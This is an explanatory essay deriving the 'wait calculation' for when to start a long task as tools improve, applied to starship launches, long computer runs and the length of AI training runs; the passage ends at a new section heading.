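# The wait calculation and historical cases of early effort overtaken by better tools

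## The question and the formula for when to start

The wait calculation finds the starting date that gives the earliest finish for a long task when the tools for that task are improving. If the task is long enough and the tools improve quickly enough, a person who waits and then works faster with better tools will finish before one who starts at once with today's tools.

The name "wait calculation" comes from Kennedy's *Interstellar Travel* (2006), which considers when to leave for another star if spaceships keep improving. Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues had already used the same calculation in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (December 1999). They applied it to computer runs that would take years, when the computing power available for a given price was doubling about every 18 months.

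Researchers and other people with long projects now face the same choice about artificial intelligence. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, described his own case in One Useful Thing's *The Lazy Tyranny of the Wait Calculation*, written while GPT-4 was still the strongest AI model. He and the game designer Justin Gary had built a game that took teams through the steps of generating ideas, and a team often had a dozen or more good ones after an hour of play. They were discussing an improved version when GPT-4 appeared. Mollick then wrote instructions that led the model through similar steps, and it produced a document with a few dozen ideas in a couple of minutes. "We could have waited," he wrote. He also wrote that without his years of building games, he could never have got an AI to help him develop one.

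Mollick's story includes both overtaken work and enabling work. Early work is *overtaken* when a later effort with better tools reaches the same result sooner, or reaches it again at a small fraction of the cost. The planned new version of the game would have been overtaken. *Enabling work* is early work that a later tool needed to exist or succeed, such as its data, its methods or the checks on its output. Mollick's years of game design were enabling work for his instructions to GPT-4. The same work can be both, and whether a person regrets starting early depends a good deal on the balance between the two.

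### Deriving the formula

The calculation uses three quantities, all measured in the same unit of time, such as months. The doubling time, h, is how long the available tool takes to double in speed. The job length, N, is how long the task would take if work began today with today's tools. The wait, s, is how long the person delays starting.

After a wait of s months, the available tool works 2^(s/h) times as fast as today's. That factor is 2 after one doubling time and 4 after two. A job of length N then takes N divided by 2^(s/h), which is the same as N·2^(−s/h). Adding the wait gives the finishing date, counted in months from today:

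finish = s + N·2^(−s/h)

With s = 0 the finish is simply N. As s grows, the first term rises by one month for every month of waiting, while the second term falls, steeply to begin with and then more and more slowly. The earliest finish comes at the point where one more month of waiting saves exactly one month of work. To find that point, take the derivative, which measures how the finishing date changes as the wait gets longer:

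change in finish per month of waiting = 1 − (ln 2 / h) · N·2^(−s/h)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and ln 2 is about 0.693. The 1 is the month that a month of waiting costs. The rest is the working time saved, and it is always the same fraction, ln 2 / h, of the time that the job would take if it started at that moment. The job keeps shrinking while the fraction stays fixed, so each further month of waiting saves less than the one before. That is why the curve has only one lowest point. Setting the expression to zero gives

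N·2^(−s/h) = h / ln 2

The left-hand side is the length of the job on the day work begins, and the right-hand side does not contain N. So whatever the size of the job, a person who picks the best starting date has the same length of work ahead, h/ln 2, or about 1.44 doubling times. A larger job requires a longer wait before it shrinks to that length.

The quantity h/ln 2 is the *break-even length*, written L from here on. Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, derived it for an arbitrary doubling time. It is also the time in which the tool's speed grows by a factor of e, about 2.72, and this is how Frenkel (2012), in *Simulations*, a paper on the pitfalls of computer simulation, set up the same sum. Solving for s gives the best wait:

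best wait = L · ln(N / L)

If N is larger than L, the logarithm is positive and some waiting helps. If N equals L, the best wait is zero. If N is smaller than L, the formula gives a negative wait, meaning the ideal starting date has already passed. Gottbrath and colleagues declined to pursue that case because it would require "the possibility of anti-slack". In practice, a job shorter than the break-even length should be started immediately, since anyone who starts the same job later will also finish it later.

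Adding the best wait to the working time L gives the earliest possible finish:

earliest finish = L · (1 + ln(N / L))

Once a job is past break-even, its earliest finish time therefore grows only with the logarithm of its length. Doubling the length delays the earliest finish by exactly one doubling time, all of it spent waiting.

### A worked example

If the doubling time is 12 months, the break-even length is 12/0.693, or 17.3 months. *You should delay engineering heavy research*, a blog post addressed to AI safety researchers, suggests a matching rate as a reasonable starting guess, with total coding time falling by half each year.

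A job that would take 36 months with today's tools is about 2.08 times the break-even length of 17.3 months. The natural logarithm of 2.08 is 0.73, so the best wait is 17.3 × 0.73, or about 12.7 months. The work then takes 17.3 months and ends at month 30, six months earlier than if it had started at once.

A job of 12 months is below the break-even length. The table sets the two jobs side by side, with all figures in months.

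| Wait before starting | Working time, 36-month job | Finish | Working time, 12-month job | Finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.0 | 36.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 6 | 25.5 | 31.5 | 8.5 | 14.5 |
| 12.7 | 17.3 | 30.0 | 5.8 | 18.5 |
| 18 | 12.7 | 30.7 | 4.2 | 22.2 |
| 24 | 9.0 | 33.0 | 3.0 | 27.0 |
| 36 | 4.5 | 40.5 | 1.5 | 37.5 |

In the first month of waiting, the tool becomes about 6% faster. This saves roughly two months of work on the longer job, which is more than the month spent waiting. On the shorter job it saves only about three weeks, so waiting makes the job finish later.

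The exact starting date makes little difference within a wide range. Anyone who begins the 36-month job between month 8 and month 18 finishes within a month of the earliest possible finishing date. A person can start much later still and finish at the same time as someone who started immediately. Gottbrath and colleagues showed that a wait of s leaves the finishing date unchanged when N = s / (1 − 2^(−s/h)). For the 36-month job, this wait is a little over 29 months, after which the work takes under seven months.

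### Five assumptions

The derivation is only a few lines long because it leaves out a lot. It rests on five assumptions, and the historical cases differ in which ones held.

**The formula assumes that the tool cannot be changed once work has begun.** It applies the speed available on the starting day to the entire job. This fits a starship crew, because after departure "their technological level will remain static" (Kennedy 2013). Frenkel made the same assumption about a computer and called it somewhat unrealistic. Epoch AI's *The Longest Training Run* estimates how long it makes sense to spend training one AI model. In one scenario, allowing the developer to swap hardware partway raised the estimate from 9.1 months to 3.6 years. Projects that use AI may be more like that scenario than like a starship voyage. In *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research*, the astronomer Barnes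 (2026) suggests that it may be worth starting an ambitious project now in the hope that more capable agents will complete it.

The formula assumes that the doubling time stays constant for the whole period and that the planner knows it in advance. Suppose someone has a job that would take 36 months with today's tools and waits 12.7 months because they expect a doubling time of 12 months. If the doubling time turns out to be 24 months, they finish at about month 37.6, later than if they had started at once. Heller warns that small changes in a growth rate have dramatic effects on such predictions. In a passage quoted on the spaceflight blog Centauri Dreams, Kennedy argued that travellers should plan on the known rate of growth and not postpone a departure in the hope of a breakthrough.

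**The formula assumes that tools improve whether or not anyone does the early work.** Speed depends only on the date, so a person who waits gets the better tool without having helped to develop it. This assumption fails for enabling work, which produces data or methods that the later tool needs and that nothing else would have produced. Putting off that work also delays the tool. One reader of *You should delay engineering heavy research* applied this point to the starship, saying that the timely thing to work on before the best launch date is better propulsion.

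**Only the finishing date matters.** Frenkel asks which group will win, the one that starts first or the one that waits for a faster computer. The formula leaves out money, effort and anything people learn on the way, so it does not apply to someone who would accept a later finish to save labour. A later effort can overtake early work by finishing sooner or by taking less time, and the formula captures only the first. Nobody who waits can finish the 12-month job before someone who starts it today, yet someone who starts it three years from now needs only six weeks.

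**The formula assumes that the whole task speeds up**, because it shrinks all of N at the same rate. Amdahl's law, a standard result in computer science, covers the case where only one stage gets faster: if that stage takes up a share f of the total time and becomes k times as fast, the whole process becomes 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k) times as fast. In an example from *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in chip design, writing a candidate design takes 20% of the time. Making that stage 20 times as fast makes the whole process only 1.235 times as fast, and even an infinitely fast tool could not push it past 1.25. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same law to work that people do with AI, where the new part of the task needs human thought and so does not speed up. Barnes sees a similar split in scientific programming, where agents can write thousands of lines of working code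 in minutes and a person may then need days or weeks to check them.

The wait formula can take this into account. If only a share p of the job gets faster, the finishing date becomes

finish = s + N·(1 − p) + N·p·2^(−s/h)

The middle term does not depend on the wait, so the best wait is now L · ln(N·p / L), and waiting helps only if the part that speeds up is longer than the break-even length. If only half of the 36-month job speeds up, that half takes 18 months at today's speed, barely above the break-even length of 17.3 months. The best wait then drops from 12.7 months to about three weeks, and the time saved drops from six months to less than half a day.

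## Interstellar travel: when to launch a starship

Novelists noticed the problem behind the wait calculation long before anyone wrote an equation for it. Bernhard Kellermann's *The Tunnel*, a German bestseller of 1913, is about building a railway tunnel under the Atlantic. According to Centauri Dreams' *A Radium Age Take on the ‘Wait Equation’* (2022), the crews dig for 24 years, and two years later the first train makes the crossing in 24 hours, compared with a week by ocean liner. By then aircraft fly between New York and Berlin in less than a day, so nobody wants to take the train.

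A. E. van Vogt's 1944 short story "Far Centaurus" applied the problem to space travel. Its crew travels for 500 years to Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, and finds it full of people who left Earth later, in ships that now make the trip in three hours. Centauri Dreams' *Incentive Trap 2 Minimizing the Wait Time* (2017) reports a conversation in which Greg Matloff, a writer on starflight, recalled a rough estimate by Robert Forward, who worked on ideas for interstellar propulsion. Forward had plotted the speed of human travel against time. If the curve was right, he said, a thousand-year ship could launch today and another ship could fly the same mission in a hundred years if it left a century later, arriving 800 years before the first.

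### Kennedy's trip to Barnard's Star

In a 2006 paper, Andrew Kennedy argued that a civilisation may keep putting off interstellar voyages as long as the voyagers can reasonably expect a faster ship to pass them and settle the destination before they arrive. He called this the *incentive trap*. If that expectation holds at every possible launch date, the civilisation never launches a voyage.

Kennedy's example is a trip to Barnard's Star, about six light years away. In the version that Centauri Dreams quotes, the first available ship travels at 150 kilometres per second, about ten times the speed of NASA's New Horizons probe, and takes 12,000 years. If the achievable speed doubles every 100 years, a ship launched after about 690 years takes only 100 years, for a total of 790. These are round numbers, and the formula derived in the previous section gives a slightly better plan from the same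 inputs, with a wait of 638 years and a journey of 144, or 782 in all. Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes Kennedy giving nearly the same result: departure in about 635 years and a journey of 145, with growth at 1.4% a year.

Other accounts of the calculation give different totals, and much of the confusion is over what grows at 1.4% a year. Kennedy's second paper, *The Wait Calculation* (2013), summarises and extends the argument, and applies the 1.4% to the power available to a civilisation. Speed grows as the square root of power, because a moving ship's energy rises with the square of its speed, so power doubles about every 50 years and speed about every 100. The paper gives a total of 1,111 years, made up of a wait of about 967 years and the same 144-year journey. The formula gives this result if the first ship travels at about 15 kilometres per second instead of 150.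 Heller describes the 1.4% as growth in speed and reports Kennedy's total as 712 years. Speed growing at that rate from New Horizons' starting point would give a total of only about 600 years, so 712 matches neither reading.

### Does the minimum dissolve the trap?

Kennedy's curve of arrival time against departure date has a single lowest point. A ship that leaves too early will be overtaken, as van Vogt's crew was, but one that leaves at the minimum arrives before any ship that leaves earlier or later. Kennedy describes that departure date as the point when the incentive to travel turns from negative to positive.

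Missing the best launch date delays arrival only slightly compared with the length of the trip. With a 100-year doubling time, a crew that leaves on the best date arrives about 44 years before one that left a century earlier and about 28 years before one that leaves a century later. Kennedy thought a civilisation able to afford several launches could spread them around the best date. Some people might be glad to go knowing that others would be there to welcome them, or would follow close behind with newer technology.

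The calculation therefore puts a limit on the wait, but for the first six centuries it leads to the same choice as the trap of endless postponement, which is to stay home. One reader of Centauri Dreams objected that deciding to wait several hundred years is the same as deciding to do nothing, because people not yet born will make their own choice whatever anyone decides now.

The guarantee also holds only while growth stays on the expected path. A sudden leap in propulsion after the best launch date would let a later ship arrive first. Kennedy thought such a leap unlikely because overall growth is the sum of many sectors, and a discovery in one rarely shifts the total. He also thought growth was hard to stop. According to Centauri Dreams' *Growing Our Way to Centauri* (2006), he argued that recessions that once lasted eight to ten years now last months. He also pointed to the Black Death,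 which killed perhaps a third of Europe's people. The population did not recover until 1600, yet within about 150 years of the plague Europeans had reached America and were improving their ships and navigation. Paul Gilster, who writes the blog and trained as a medievalist, found this optimism hard to accept.

If growth falters, crews that leave early gain. Suppose speed doubles every century for 300 years and then stops improving. A crew that leaves in year 300 travels for 1,500 years and arrives in year 1,800. A crew that keeps to the original plan and leaves in year 638 arrives 338 years later. Kennedy used this asymmetry to argue that waiting out of fear of future technology is irrational. His argument is fair for departures near the minimum, but much weaker as a reason to leave now on a voyage of 12,000 years.

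### Heller's faster clock

René Heller, an astronomer at the Max Planck Institute for Solar System Research, returned to the question in 2017 because of Breakthrough Starshot, a proposal to use ground-based lasers to push gram-sized probes with light sails to 20% of the speed of light. The nominal launch date was about 2040, and the probes would reach Alpha Centauri about 20 years later. Heller asked whether it would make sense to launch them at once or wait a few years for something better.

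He replaced Kennedy's growth rate with one drawn from speed records. The first steam locomotive moved at about one metre per second in 1804, and Voyager 1 was leaving the solar system at about 17,000 metres per second in 2015. Speed therefore doubled roughly 14 times in 211 years, or once every 15 years, which is growth of 4.72% a year. At that rate, the break-even travel time falls from Kennedy's 144 years to 21.6, so there is no benefit in delaying a launch to any target that can already be reached within about 22 years.

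A probe moving at more than half the speed of light cannot double its speed, so Heller instead assumed that the energy given to the probe quadruples every 15 years. At low speeds, this doubles its speed. Close to the speed of light, extra energy adds less and less speed, so waiting helps less and the best launch date comes earlier.

The correction is tiny for Alpha Centauri. Heller supposed that a ten-gram probe could already make the trip in 100 years, and found that the best wait was 32.8 years instead of 33.1. By then the probe could travel at 19.6% of the speed of light, a threshold he found to be the same whatever the starting speed. Once a probe can launch at that speed, further waiting would not get it there sooner. The threshold is higher for more distant stars, rising to 36% of the speed of light for Sirius, at 8.6 light years, and 57% for 70 Ophiuchi, at 16.6.

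Heller presents the 19.6% as agreeing with Starshot's 20%, but the agreement depends on his 15-year doubling time. The threshold for Alpha Centauri is roughly the speed that covers 4.3 light years in one break-even length, and a 15-year doubling happens to give a trip close to Starshot's 20 years. Heller allows an error of five years either way in the doubling time, which puts the threshold between roughly 15% and 30% of the speed of light. With Kennedy's 100-year doubling, it would be about 3%.

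No Starshot probe has flown, and no spacecraft has come near a fifth of the speed of light. Without such a jump in speed, Heller's trend line reaches that level only in 2191. By the same formula, the best time to launch for Alpha Centauri would then be about 2191, with arrival around 2213.

### Dates from energy

Marc Millis of the Tau Zero Foundation, which promotes interstellar research, called this problem the "incessant obsolescence postulate", meaning that whenever a probe leaves, a later one with more modern equipment will arrive sooner. In *Energy, Incessant Obsolescence, and the First Interstellar Missions*, Millis (2010) used energy as the measure and asked when a launch would first become possible, rather than when it would be best to launch.

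World energy production grew by an average of 1.89% a year between 1980 and 2007. Millis estimated what share of its energy a society would devote to a major space mission by comparing the Space Shuttle's launch energy with total US energy use. He used the highest annual share, about 1.3 millionths, which occurred in 1985. He then estimated the energy needed for two missions: a 500-person colony ship that only has to escape the Sun's gravity, with no particular destination, and a ten-tonne probe that reaches Alpha Centauri, stops there and gets its data home within 75 years.

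Even in the ideal case, where all the energy goes into motion and there is no propellant to carry, the colony ship could not leave until about 2200 and the probe until about 2500. With an advanced rocket, the dates become about 2500 and 2600. The colony ship can leave first, despite being heavier, because it needs a speed of only 42 kilometres per second, compared with about 18,000 for the probe. Millis gave very wide error bands. In the ideal case, the colony ship leaves in 2106 if energy growth is one standard deviation above its average, and in 4220 if it is one standard deviation below.

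He took some comfort from two earlier studies that had also put the first interstellar mission about two centuries away, one from 1968 based on money and one from 1982 based on speed. But the agreement also means that the estimated wait did not get shorter in the 42 years between the first study and his own.

### How far the growth rate moves the answer

Millis's energy figures also give a growth rate for the wait calculation. If speed follows the square root of energy, energy growth of 1.89% a year doubles speed every 74 years, which is much nearer to Kennedy's rate than to Heller's. The table applies the formula to the six-light-year trip to Barnard's Star for four growth rates and two starting speeds. At each growth rate, the journey time is the same for both starting speeds. All times are in years.

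| Assumed growth per year | Speed doubles every | Journey | Wait plus journey, starting from 150 km/s | Wait plus journey, starting from 15 km/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4% in power | 100 | 144 | 782 | 1,114 |
| 1.89% in energy | 74 | 107 | 611 | 857 |
| 1.4% in speed | 50 | 72 | 441 | 607 |
| 4.72% in speed | 15 | 22 | 158 | 208 |

A first ship ten times slower adds 332 years to the total at the slowest growth rate and 50 at the fastest. The choice of growth rate matters far more, since it changes the total about fivefold. One standard deviation either way in Millis's energy data corresponds to speed doubling every 39 years or every 870, a range too wide for a planner to set a launch date.

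### Is there a trend at all?

The calculation therefore depends on whether speed grows at a steady, measurable rate. Heller worked out what would follow if that growth continued, without claiming that it would. Appell (2020) redid the calculation in *When should we launch a spaceship to another star system?* and ran into the same problem, the assumption that attainable speed will keep rising exponentially forever.

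Readers of Centauri Dreams' *The Incentive Trap* (2017) criticized the trend line, and several of their objections seriously weaken it. One was that the line starts from a slow locomotive when horses could already gallop at 45 miles per hour over short distances. Starting the line from a horse in 1804 lengthens the doubling time from 15 years to about 22. The break-even length becomes 31 years, and the threshold speed for Alpha Centauri drops to about 14% of the speed of light. Heller had found that an error of a factor of two in his first or last speed changes the doubling time by only about a year, but the horse is about 20 times as fast as the locomotive.

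Another reader pointed out that Voyager 1's speed should be dated to the 1970s, when NASA launched it, not 2015. With that correction, speed doubled about every 12 years until 1977 and has not grown since, because no later craft has left the solar system faster. The Parker Solar Probe reached a record 191 kilometres per second in late 2024, and at that speed a trip to Proxima Centauri would take about 6,600 years, according to Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Flight* (2025). But the probe got that speed by falling towards the Sun, so its record doesn't show how fast a craft can leave the solar system.

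The plateau in top speeds fits a different pattern, in which each technology improves quickly, levels off, and gives way to another. On this view, chemical rockets have reached their limit, and speeds will rise again when someone gets a new kind of propulsion to work. We cannot predict when that will happen by extrapolating from the speeds of trains and aeroplanes.

Readers also complained that the chart mixes crewed vehicles with uncrewed probes. The difference matters because of the energy required. Speed growth of 4.72% a year requires the energy per kilogram of craft to grow by about 9.7% a year, roughly five times as fast as world energy production grew in Millis's data. A civilisation can sustain that growth for a while by sending smaller craft. By Heller's figures, a hundred seconds of the full output of China's Three Gorges Dam would bring a ten-gram probe to 7.1% of the speed of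 light and a one-kilogram probe to only 0.7%. A ship with a crew can't be made that small, so for crewed travel the slower rows of the table are more believable.

### Who builds the faster ship?

In a comment on Centauri Dreams, Kennedy said that innovations depend on the overall growth rate. If so, a growing economy will produce faster ships whether or not anyone is working on starships, and the only loss from waiting is time.

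Spacecraft speeds since 1977 are evidence against his prediction. World energy production grew by about two thirds between 1980 and 2007, which by his square-root rule should have made departing spacecraft nearly 30% faster, but they got no faster. This is only moderate evidence, because no mission in that period badly needed the extra speed. But that is close to the critics' point that speed rises when somebody wants it and pays for it. Another reader gave the example of a drive powered by nuclear explosions, which no business on Earth would develop for its own purposes.

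A slow mission can also collect data that a later one cannot. The Voyagers will fall silent tens of thousands of years before they could cover the distance to another star, but they have recorded conditions at the edge of the solar system at times that no later craft can go back and measure. As readers of Centauri Dreams pointed out, this makes a slow probe worth launching even if a faster one passes it.

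Millis had reached a similar position, arguing that incessant obsolescence is a reason to wait only if the aim is to arrive first. People who want to escape a threatened Earth care about when they leave, and for those who want to stimulate technology he recommended launching soon and often. Kennedy's voyagers are in a race, because he assumed that only the first to arrive could count on a return on their investment. In 2013 Kennedy advised the designers of Project Icarus, a starship study, to drop their robotic probe and start developing a crewed colony mission immediately, which is compatible with launching it late.

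One commenter on Kennedy's work compared the starship with a computation he had run in 1982, which took a year on a $100,000 machine and would later have taken under two hours on an old home computer. He wrote that waiting would have worked for him only because he was not the one making the hardware; other people's purchases paid for the faster machine.

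## Long computations on computers that keep improving

Computers suit the wait calculation better than starships do, because computer speed has grown quickly and people have measured it for decades. Gottbrath and four colleagues at the University of Arizona's Steward Observatory wrote their 1999 paper partly as a joke, and it took them two days, according to a footnote to the word "slacking" in the title. But the paper considers a realistic case, in which a research group with a fixed sum of money buys a computer on the day its calculation starts and runs that computer until the calculation finishes.

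If computing power doubles every 18 months, waiting can finish a job sooner only if the job would take more than 26 months on a computer bought today. The paper's main example is a job that would take 41.2 months. A group that waits a year can buy a machine 1.59 times as fast, which does the job in 26 months. It finishes in month 38, about 3.25 months sooner than a group that started at once, and it has had a year for other things. The paper also claims that a ten-month wait finishes a 40-month job five months early, but its own formula gives 2.8 months, which is the most that any wait could save.

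Waiting a year saves only 8% of the total time, and the paper is more useful as a guide to choosing problems. A group gets the most from its money with calculations that will run for 26 months on the machine it buys when it starts. Larger calculations are better left for a later machine.

Frenkel, a chemist at Cambridge, put the threshold at 2.17 years, the same 26 months. His advice was for people in his own field who simulate the motion of molecules and like to set records for the largest system or the longest run. He compared this to the search for ever larger prime numbers, where somebody soon breaks each record. He accepted that a group may have a good reason to rush a massive simulation when a real problem lies just out of reach and competitors are after it too. But if the run would take several years, competitors can buy a faster computer later and still finish first, so he thought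 it "not useful to buy a computer" for such a job. The threshold refers to calendar time, so a calculation that uses a thousand processor-years but finishes in a month on a large machine is a short job.

### How the 26 months have changed

Frenkel also warned that Moore's law, the source of the 18-month doubling, is an extrapolation that will fail at some point. The rate of improvement now depends on the kind of calculation. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) measured progress from the mid-2000s to 2025 in the chips that do most AI training and much scientific computing. Speed grew fastest for low-precision (16-bit) arithmetic, which AI can tolerate, and more slowly for the 64-bit arithmetic that many scientific simulations need. Memory also grew more slowly than low-precision speed, and some programs spend most of their time moving data in and out of memory.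 The last column applies the break-even formula to each rate.

| What limits the calculation | Doubling time (years) | Break-even length (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic | 1.43 | 2.1 |
| 32-bit arithmetic | 1.67 | 2.4 |
| 64-bit arithmetic | 2.05 to 3.79 | 3.0 to 5.5 |
| Memory size and bandwidth | 3.29 to 3.41 | 4.7 to 4.9 |

By Frenkel's rule, a simulation that needs two and a half years should wait, but if it uses 64-bit arithmetic on these chips, it should start now. A group with a fixed budget has even more reason to start, because the price of a chip doubled about every five years over the same period. The 16-bit speed that a given sum bought therefore doubled only about every two years, which raises the break-even length from 2.1 years to 2.9.

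### A deadline instead of a fixed job

Training a large AI model is a slightly different problem. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers by running it over huge amounts of data, and the job has no fixed size, because more compute (total calculation) generally gives a better model. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, therefore fixed the release date and asked when to start training to fit in the most compute, rather than when a given job would finish.

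Let T be the deadline and S the starting date, both in years from now. The budget buys hardware on the starting date, and the speed it buys grows continuously at a rate g per year from a present value of H. The run then lasts T − S years, so

compute by the deadline = H·e^(gS)·(T − S)

Starting late gives a faster machine but less time to use it. Taking the derivative with respect to S shows how the total changes with each extra bit of delay:

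change in compute per year of delay = H·e^(gS)·[g·(T − S) − 1]

The −1 stands for the running time that the delay uses up. The other term is the gain from a faster machine, and it applies to the whole of the remaining run, so it is large for long runs and small for short ones. The gain and the loss balance when g·(T − S) = 1, which means that the best run lasts

T − S = 1/g

If a tool's speed doubles every h years, then e^(gh) = 2, so g = ln 2 / h. The break-even length L from the general formula is therefore 1/g = h / ln 2, whatever the deadline or budget.

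The two calculations must agree, because the plan that does the most work in a given time also finishes that amount of work soonest. Suppose a run of length 1/g does the most work possible by the deadline. If another starting date could finish the same work sooner, the developer could use the leftover time to do more, so the first run would not have done the most.

A run moderately shorter or longer than the ideal length still gets most of the maximum compute. A run x times the ideal length gets a fraction x·e^(1−x) of the maximum, which is 82% at half the ideal length and 74% at double.

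### From 3.55 years to 8.6 months

Epoch AI's first estimate, from August 2022, counted only improvements in hardware. The performance a dollar bought was doubling every 2.46 years, so g was 0.281 and the ideal run lasted 3.55 years. But developers who wait also gain better algorithms, which reach the same result with less compute. Their budgets were also rising fast. When several factors grow exponentially and multiply together, their growth rates add, so each one shortens the ideal run.

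| What improves while the developer waits | Combined rate g | Best length of run |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 0.28 | 3.55 years |
| Hardware and algorithms | 0.82 | 1.2 years |
| Hardware and budget | 1.31 | 9.1 months |
| Hardware, algorithms and budget | 1.85 | 6.5 months |

These figures assume that the developer buys all the chips at the start. If it can use rising income to buy more during the run, it has no reason to wait for a bigger budget. In May 2026 Epoch AI added a case that combines buying chips during the run with better algorithms, assuming that the developer chooses the training method at the start and keeps it. The best run in that case lasts 10.2 months.

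The rate of algorithmic progress was the weakest input. The 2022 figure came from a finding, based on image-recognition models, that the compute needed for a given result had fallen 44-fold in seven years. A later Epoch AI estimate put algorithmic progress at 3x a year and hardware progress at 1.35x a year, and left out budgets because developers can add chips mid-run. The natural logarithms of 3 and 1.35 are 1.10 and 0.30, which add up to 1.40, and 1/1.40 of a year is 8.6 months, with an interval from 6.1 to 14.2 months.

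Most of the width of that interval comes from uncertainty about algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's range of 2x to 6x a year alone moves the answer from 12 months to under six. Hardware matters much less. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts growth in chip performance per dollar since 2023 at 49% a year, and using that figure instead of 35% lowers the answer only from 8.6 months to about 8.0.

The training time of the largest language models had meanwhile grown by about 1.4x a year since 2020. Epoch AI calculated that if this continued, runs would reach the 8.6-month limit around May 2027, with a range from August 2025 to September 2029. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* uses a limit of one year instead, which moves the date to about 2029. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute, so once runs stop getting longer,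 compute can keep growing at the same pace only if developers add chips faster.

### A test against 95 training runs

In spring 2023, a student in a mentoring programme between Epoch AI and the Harvard AI Safety Team checked whether developers behave as the model assumes. *Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”* started from Epoch AI's records of 746 training runs. Most did not give the length of the run, and after the student removed these and a few others, 95 were left.

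The longest run, from 2019, lasted 4,320 hours, or six months. This exceeded the tightest limit, 5.4 months based on figures from the time, but was well below the others. The student counted this as weak support for the model, since many other explanations would also predict runs shorter than nine months.

The model fit the evidence on developers' chip choices much less well. The average run used a chip that was 2.54 years old and gave about half the performance per dollar of the best chips then on sale. Chips averaged 2.53 years old in runs of over 100 hours and three years old in runs above 10^20 operations. Developers were not buying the best chips available, so it is hard to believe that they put off training to wait for better ones.

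The model also implies that, among runs from the same year, the longer ones should have started earlier and so used worse hardware. The student found this pattern only in 2016, a year with four data points.

Another result is weaker evidence. Longer runs got far more compute per dollar, with length accounting for about 85% of the variation among the long runs. If developers were choosing the best length, running for longer should not have helped. But compute per dollar is the hardware's speed per dollar multiplied by the run's length, and lengths ranged from hours to months, so a strong correlation was almost bound to appear, as the student acknowledged.

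The student also asked AI researchers how they chose the length of a run. Many did not answer or could not share the information. The useful replies came from people connected with EleutherAI, an open research group, who wrote that hardware and software progress is too hard to predict to plan around. An open group may not plan as a large company does, but the chip data support their account. The student was more than 95% confident that the model does not describe how developers chose the length of past runs, and 85% confident that this would stay true.

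Epoch AI largely accepted the point about motives in its reply to *Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”*. Developers mostly weigh how much a model is still improving against the attention and market share they lose by releasing it late. Epoch AI still defended a limit of roughly a year, arguing that a much longer run would lose out to later ones whatever its developer's motives. This claim is weaker than the original model's, and the data do not contradict it.

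### Run lengths since the test

Epoch AI has since published a longer list of training times, which shows that the six-month maximum was too low. OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, trained for 296 days in a run published in December 2019. DreamerV3, a much smaller game-playing system from 2023, trained for 272 days. Both runs lasted longer than 8.6 months, so that limit is not a hard one. The length of training runs for notable models of all kinds has grown by about 1.2x a year since 2010.

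Training times for the largest language models, however, stopped growing after GPT-4. GPT-3 trained for 15 days in 2020, and GPT-4, released in March 2023, trained for 95. Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra then took 100 days, Meta's Llama 3.1 took 89, and xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, took 90. Growth of 1.4x a year from GPT-4's 95 days would have led to about 180 days by then. Grok 3 used about 17 times as much compute as GPT-4 in slightly less time, so the increase came from more and better chips.

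This makes the 2027 forecast look early. If growth of 1.4x a year had resumed from Grok 3's 90 days, runs would reach 8.6 months in the spring of 2028. That is inside Epoch AI's range, but there was no sign of growth resuming in the two years after GPT-4. The newest entry on the list, from July 2025, is a 133-day run for a fairly small model by LG, so the list does not show what developers did in 2026.

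### Why the calculation did not describe them

In the formula, hardware improves a little every day, but new chips actually come out every one to two years. Most training runs are shorter than that gap, so a developer who delays a run by a month or two usually buys the same chip. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

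When progress comes in jumps, a simpler rule replaces the formula. If a chip k times as fast is w months away, then waiting for it finishes a job of N months sooner only if w + N/k is less than N, or

w < N·(1 − 1/k)

Waiting for a chip twice as fast saves time only if the wait is shorter than half the time the job would take on the current chip. For a three-month training run, the new chip must be less than six weeks away, while for the 41.2-month job from 1999 it could be up to 20 months away. Epoch AI argued that allowing for jumps in chip performance would change the best length for a run by only a few months. That is a small correction to a run of 3.55 years, but most of the runs that developers carry out last only a few months.

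Progress in software is not steady either. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, looked at OpenAI's figures for the error of 13 of its models in predicting a fixed sample of the company's own code. The error had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Some of that may come from larger training runs, so it doesn't translate directly into a new value of g. But anyone who had planned a run in 2025 on the earlier trend would have greatly underestimated what a year's wait would bring.

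The formula also assumes that one run bears the full price of the chips, as if the developer threw them away at the deadline. Under that assumption, with hardware improving at the 2022 rate, a three-month run would get only about 18% of the compute that the same money could buy with a run of the ideal length. Developers avoid this loss because they keep using the chips or rent them out. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) therefore counted only the share of the chips' life that each run used up, which put the cost of GPT-4 at $40 million. If developers could rent any number of chips for any length of time, the best plan would be to wait until the last moment and then rent an enormous number. This is impossible because a training run can only use so many chips at once, but it shows why real runs can be far shorter than 1/g without wasting money.

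Developers also have other uses for their chips before the final training run starts. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, describe companies using most of their research compute for experiments, generating training data and models they never release. A developer who delays the final run usually does this work in the meantime, which improves the run, whereas the formula treats the wait as idle time.

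Finally, developers can change their hardware or methods partway through a run. People from EleutherAI claimed, second-hand, that OpenAI had switched hardware while training GPT-4 and that this made the run longer. They added that new training methods can also lengthen a run, because developers stop to adopt them.

OpenAI kept changing the design and settings of OpenAI Five during its 296 days of training. It then trained a new version from scratch with the final design, using 20% as much training, and the new version won 98% of its games against the old one. OpenAI could not have avoided the longer run by starting with the final design, because it found that design only through the longer run.

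## Calculation by hand before electronic computers

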